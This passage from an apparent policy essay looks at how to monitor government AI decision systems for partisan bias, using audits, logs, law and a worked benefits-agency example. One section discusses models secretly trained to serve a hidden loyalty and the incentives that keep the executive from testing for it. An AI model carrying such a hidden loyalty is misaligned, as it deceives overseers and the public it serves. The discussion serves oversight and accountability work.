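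A national score would also tend to make more transparent countries look worse. Little and Meng warned that better communications can make undemocratic behaviour more visible without making it more common. Similarly, a country with complete logs and independent monitors will find more bias than one that keeps no logs. If the score ignores agencies without data, a government can improve its ranking by shutting down its worst agency's log. But if the score counts missing data as evidence of bias, a poor country with paper files will look repressive.

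These objections seem stronger than the case for a score, at least until many countries keep comparable logs. Publishing a table for each country would be more useful, with one row per agency showing the size of the gap, its margin of error, how long it has lasted and which AI model the agency uses. The most serious individual decisions should be in a separate list, so that averaging doesn't hide them. V-Dem's experts could use both when they rate a country, as long as the tables also show which agencies nobody has been able to examine.

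## Who could run the monitoring, and what should follow an alarm?

The benefits agency already has the decision log, so it could start monitoring its AI right away. But any bias it found would embarrass the agency and perhaps its minister. An outside body would have more reason to look for bias, but it would find the records harder to get.

### Access, skill and motive

| Possible monitor | Access to the log | Skill | Motive to find a tilt |
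|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Complete | Knows the rules, may lack statisticians | Weak, because it would expose itself |
| The AI company | Often none | Knows the model, but not benefits law | Weak, because the government is a customer |
| Inspector general | Legal right within one agency | Auditors and investigators | Depends on who can dismiss them |
| National audit office | Legal right across agencies | Auditors, some technical staff | Fairly strong if it answers to the legislature |
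| Statistics office | Can link many agencies' records | Excellent statisticians | Weak, because it needs agencies' goodwill |
| Legislature | Can demand records | Few technical staff | Strong for the opposition, weak for the governing party |
| Courts | Whatever the parties must hand over | Rely on experts | None until somebody sues |
| Outside researchers | Published data and leaks | Varies, often high | Strong, though some favour a party |

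The agency's own staff are probably the best people to run the weekly charts, because they know the rules and can correct a simple mistake the same day. But they shouldn't be the only people who see the results.

Limits on keeping data count against having the AI company run the monitoring. Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, points out in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that government contracts often require "zero data retention", so the company can't keep what the agency sends it. Forethought is mainly worried about military, intelligence and police uses, but ordinary agencies also restrict how companies handle data. Since 19 October 2026, a standard clause for new contracts through the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has required companies to keep government data apart from other customers'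 data and normally to delete it when the contract ends (MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*).

These rules protect claimants, so letting the company keep more data would be a poor solution. The same clause gives the agency an audit trail with a summary of the steps the system records. The agency has to save its own copy before the contract ends, or it may lose the evidence.

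Courts are slow, but they can force a government to produce records. In the humanities grants case, most of the evidence about ChatGPT came out only because Judge McMahon ordered the government to hand over more documents.

### Would a government look for bias in its own favour?

In *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman discuss models secretly trained to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests. They note that every institution now in a position to evaluate the most advanced models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. They argue that these institutions have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but no incentive to look for loyalty to the executive itself.

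The executive also has power over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. Other parts of the executive control export licences for chips, enforce competition law and decide which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. A company may therefore adjust its model to please the government without being asked. The access an official needs to check a model for loyalty could also help them shape it.

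A dispute in early 2026 shows how much leverage the government has over AI companies. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude after Anthropic and the Department of War disagreed about restrictions on its use, and that GSA ended the company's government-wide agreement. This doesn't show that any company has tilted a model to keep a contract.

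Governments do have some incentive to find and report bias in their AI systems. A new administration has good reason to examine the systems it inherits from its rivals, and some officials would report bias out of professional pride. But neither incentive does much to help someone whose claim the AI wrongly refuses this year.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch with legal authority to test the AI models the government uses. The team could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, a new body, or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. Until that team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial versions of the same models. They think companies might cooperate, because a company under pressure to plant a hidden loyalty in a model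 could reply that the testers would find it.

Testing models would not have caught the tilt in the humanities grants, which came from the question Justin Fox typed into ChatGPT. A monitor needs access to the instructions and decisions as well as the model. Forethought's proposals come closer to providing this. Forethought wants comprehensive logs of government AI use that count as federal records, software that automatically reports suspicious AI behaviour to a court or congressional committee, and more capacity at GAO to audit AI in national security. It also wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress.

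### Secrecy, cost and capture

An agency can object that its records are too sensitive for outsiders. GAO responds that it must keep them as confidential as the head of the agency does, and that it has routinely done so. The technical question of how to audit models that contain sensitive information is less settled. A dozen privacy experts convened by GAO listed it among ten privacy challenges in using AI, and it is one of the eight that GAO found White House guidance did not fully address, according to FedScoop's *OMB’s AI guidance falls short on privacy, watchdog says*.

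Cost is a serious objection only for small systems. If a few analysts and their computers cost £250,000 a year, monitoring adds £25 to the cost of deciding each of the benefits agency's 10,000 claims. In a national system that decides a million claims, it adds 25p per claim.

Capture by a party is harder to prevent. Both parties will want to control the monitor, because whoever does can choose which gaps to investigate and which to explain away. Long fixed terms protect its head from the current government, but they can also entrench the previous government's choice, as with the Hungarian budget council. An easier protection is to publish the analysis plan in advance and let a second team, chosen by the opposition, run it on the same records. If the two teams disagree, they have to identify the assumption that caused the disagreement.

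### Watchdogs that agencies ignore

A legal right to see records doesn't guarantee that agencies will hand them over. GAO spent 18 months trying to find out what six DOGE teams could do inside government computer systems. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that four agencies gave GAO enough information to show that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, but not how much access they had. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs didn't respond to GAO's requests for information on DOGE's access.

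The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) told GAO that NOAA didn't believe GAO had the legal authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party. GAO rejects this view. If NOAA's view prevailed, the politicians with the most reason to look for partisan bias could not request an audit. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so they will chair the committees from January and the objection will stop mattering, at least until their own party holds the presidency.

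Agencies resisted GAO under President Biden too. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* cites a GAO complaint from 2024 that the Department of Education had "regularly delayed" providing information, until members of Congress intervened.

Good logs make an auditor's work much easier when the agency cooperates. GAO checked sign-in records to find out whether DOGE staff had used certain systems at the National Labor Relations Board, and found no sign-ins to their accounts between 16 April and 25 July 2025. Auditors could use the same kind of record to rule out bias at an agency as easily as to confirm it.

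Having several watchdogs helps. The SBA didn't answer GAO, but its own inspector general reported in September 2026 that the agency needed an AI governance board and a better way to classify high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Members of Congress can also ask questions directly, though a request from the minority carries little force on its own. In October, two ranking House members requested a private briefing on how the administration keeps records of its use of AI to inform military operations (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

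A sensible arrangement would have the agency run the charts, a statistics office attach local election results, and an audit office outside the executive receive every alarm when the agency does. Researchers could check the published totals.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules on government AI in the European Union or the United States requires an agency to compare how its AI treats voters of different parties.

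The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*) comes closest. From 2 December 2027, systems that decide eligibility for public benefits must keep automatic logs. Developers must examine the systems' data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights and keep monitoring the systems after selling them. Public authorities must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Systems that public authorities already use may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

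These duties have two weaknesses. The developer has the main duty to look for bias but may never see a real decision. And an agency may delete its logs after six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires it to keep them longer. With six months of logs, the benefits agency has about 2,500 claims from each type of district and about a 63% chance of detecting a 3-point gap, compared with about 90% with a full year of logs.

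The US memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave federal agencies until April 2026 to make their high-impact AI meet minimum standards or stop using it. Agencies must test each system, assess its impact, monitor it for harm and, when appropriate, give people a human review and a chance to appeal. The monitoring covers possible violations of privacy, civil rights and civil liberties law. This might include punishment for protesting, but an analyst could follow the memo without ever comparing how the AI treats two parties' voters.

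The required independent reviewer works for the agency, but not on the team that developed the system. The agency's chief AI officer can waive the standards, and the memo exempts intelligence agencies and many pilot programs. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency for ignoring it.

Agencies can also avoid the standards by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the Environmental Protection Agency had reclassified one system and the Department of Energy two. NASA was still developing monitoring protocols for its only high-impact system. Homeland Security and Justice were among five departments that had not published updated inventories.

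In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management said that AI used to help evaluate federal job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact rules (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Governments have long given public jobs to their supporters, so hiring would be among the first decisions to monitor for partisan bias.

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" does address politics, by requiring the language models that agencies buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. For example, they may ask a supplier for the results of tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics.

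But the order covers what a model writes, not what an agency decides. It bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". Fox prompted ChatGPT to look for DEI, so his use would fit that exception. Agency staff must have a way to report biased outputs, but there is no such requirement for the people the agency refuses. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

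GSA dropped most of the neutrality language from its October 2026 contract clause. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thinks the new version leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did. But he told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. A government that decides what counts as ideological could use a neutrality rule to demand biased models.

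### Finding the systems

Nobody can monitor a system they don't know about. Many governments now publish registers of their AI, but these can leave out a lot. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register that Canada released in November 2025. The entries came from 42 of the federal government's more than 200 organisations. Some of the others may not use AI, but the register doesn't show which.

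One apparent omission is Chinook, a tool that Canada's immigration department has used to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. An applicant who searched the register for Chinook would find nothing. The tool may be listed under another name, or the department may not count it as AI.

Systems for government employees rather than the public make up about 86% of those listed, but they can still affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags travellers and goods that may pose a risk, and draws on 28 banks of personal information. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review its flags. A monitor would have to ask whether officers can ignore a flag, how often they do, and what happens to the traveller.

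Outsiders can detect some government AI use without relying on the government's own account. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged almost none of the text from 2021. By early 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. On average, the program flagged 5% of the text in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones.

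*Military Review*, a US Army journal, had one of the higher American scores, at 10%. The score is useful because the Defense Department doesn't have to list its AI uses in the public inventory. The program found no sign of AI writing in the White House science office's releases.

The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it provides only weak evidence about how decisions are made. Light rewriting can fool a detector, and a detector's accuracy may differ between languages. Pangram also helped to fund the study. Most importantly, a person may make a decision and use AI only to write it up. If AI-written text suddenly appeared in the benefits agency's refusal letters, and the agency had listed no AI in the register, a monitor should ask why but shouldn't assume that AI was deciding claims.

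### From the alarm to the cause

Suppose the alarm goes off after the benefits agency's AI has decided 10,000 claims under instructions dated 1 March. It has approved 70% of the 5,000 from government districts and 67% of the 5,000 from opposition districts.

The monitor copies the log, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and checks it for missing records. A separate body numbered every claim on arrival, and 60 of those numbers are missing from the log. Even if all 60 claims came from opposition districts and the AI approved every one, the gap would only shrink from 3 points to 2.6. The monitor also checks for duplicates and for changes in how offices record withdrawn claims, and finds nothing unusual.

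Officials from another agency then make new decisions on a random sample of the claims. They apply the law instead of the AI's instructions, and don't see the AI's answers or, as far as possible, the claimants' addresses. Out of 200 refusals from each type of district, they would have approved 8 from government districts and 26 from opposition districts. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 100 samples. They also reread 200 approvals from each type of district and disagree with six from each, so undeserved approvals don't seem to explain the gap.

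Ten officials spending two hours on each file need about a month for the 800 cases. If the two numbers had been 8 and 9, the gap would more likely have come from real differences between the claims, and the monitor could have published that finding and closed the case.

Meanwhile, an analyst runs the paired test on 1,000 old claims, giving the AI two copies of each, with letters from councillors of different parties. The AI gives both copies the same answer in 990 cases, and the other ten split evenly between the parties, so it apparently isn't reacting to party. But the AI gave "no proof of tenancy" as the reason for 28 of the 34 refusals that the officials would have reversed.

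To see whether the model or its instructions caused the tilt, the analyst runs the previous year's claims through every combination of the old and new versions:

| Gap in favour of government districts | Old instructions | Instructions of 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1 points | 2.9 points |
| New model | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |

Changing the instructions adds 2.8 points, while changing the model makes almost no difference. The law allows either a landlord's letter or a formal agreement as proof of tenancy. The AI accepted letters until 1 March, but since then it has accepted only formal agreements, which fewer people in opposition districts have.

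If the old instructions had produced the same gap, the analyst would have looked next at the officials. For example, they might have been overriding the AI's refusals more often in government districts. The log's human field would show this.

The audit office can't tell from the log why somebody changed the instructions. The change could have been a clumsy attempt to reduce fraud or a minister's favour to the party. The office would need emails and interviews to find out, and the agency should restore the old instructions without waiting for the answer.

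### Publishing the result and reopening cases

Publicizing alarms before they are investigated could mislead people, because a system with 1,000 charts might raise 50 false ones a year. But if a minister can decide when an investigation is finished, it may last until after the election. The law could require the monitor to record each alarm with a date and publish the outcome within, say, 90 days, even if the alarm was false. A report on this case should give the size of the gap, its margin of error, the wording of the instructions and the number of people affected, without identifying them.

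According to the log, 230 of the 3,150 refusals rested on the tenancy rule, 190 in opposition districts and 40 in government districts. The agency can reopen just those in 460 hours, whereas rereading every refusal would take 6,300. If all 230 claimants qualify, the approval rate rises to 70.8% in both types of district.

The 40 people in government districts should get the same review and back payments as the other 190. The rule wronged them too, and correcting only one side's cases would itself be partisan. The agency should also invite new claims from people who gave up on claiming when they heard about the rule, since they don't appear in the log.

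Acting quickly matters more than being certain of the cause, because the AI wrongly refuses about 19 more people every month that the new instructions remain in force. Restoring the old instructions as soon as the officials' sample confirms the problem does little harm, even if the full explanation takes another two months.

### Who chose the rule?

The procedure worked because the law accepted a landlord's letter. If parliament had passed a law requiring a formal agreement, the officials would have upheld the same refusals and the monitor would have reported no errors, even though the opposition's voters would still have lost their benefits.

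*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) criticises audits for this reason. Its main example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients with comparable illnesses, the algorithm underestimated their needs. A better measure of need would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

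An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs could have approved it. Ragnedda and Ruiu call the broader danger "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict and an audit then makes that choice look like a neutral technical standard. They want auditors to establish who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They think existing impact assessments and purchasing rules could include these questions without a new regulator.

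For the tenancy rule, an auditor would ask which official or minister proposed it, what alternatives they considered and how much fraud they expected it to prevent. If the government had estimated the rule's effect in each district but not its effect on fraud, that would suggest a partisan motive.

After an alarm, it seems better for the monitor to publish who chose the rule and whom it hurt, and to leave its repeal to parliament, the courts and voters. Elected governments are entitled to choose policies that help some people more than others. Unelected auditors who could veto those choices would hold political power themselves, and each party would have even more reason to capture them.
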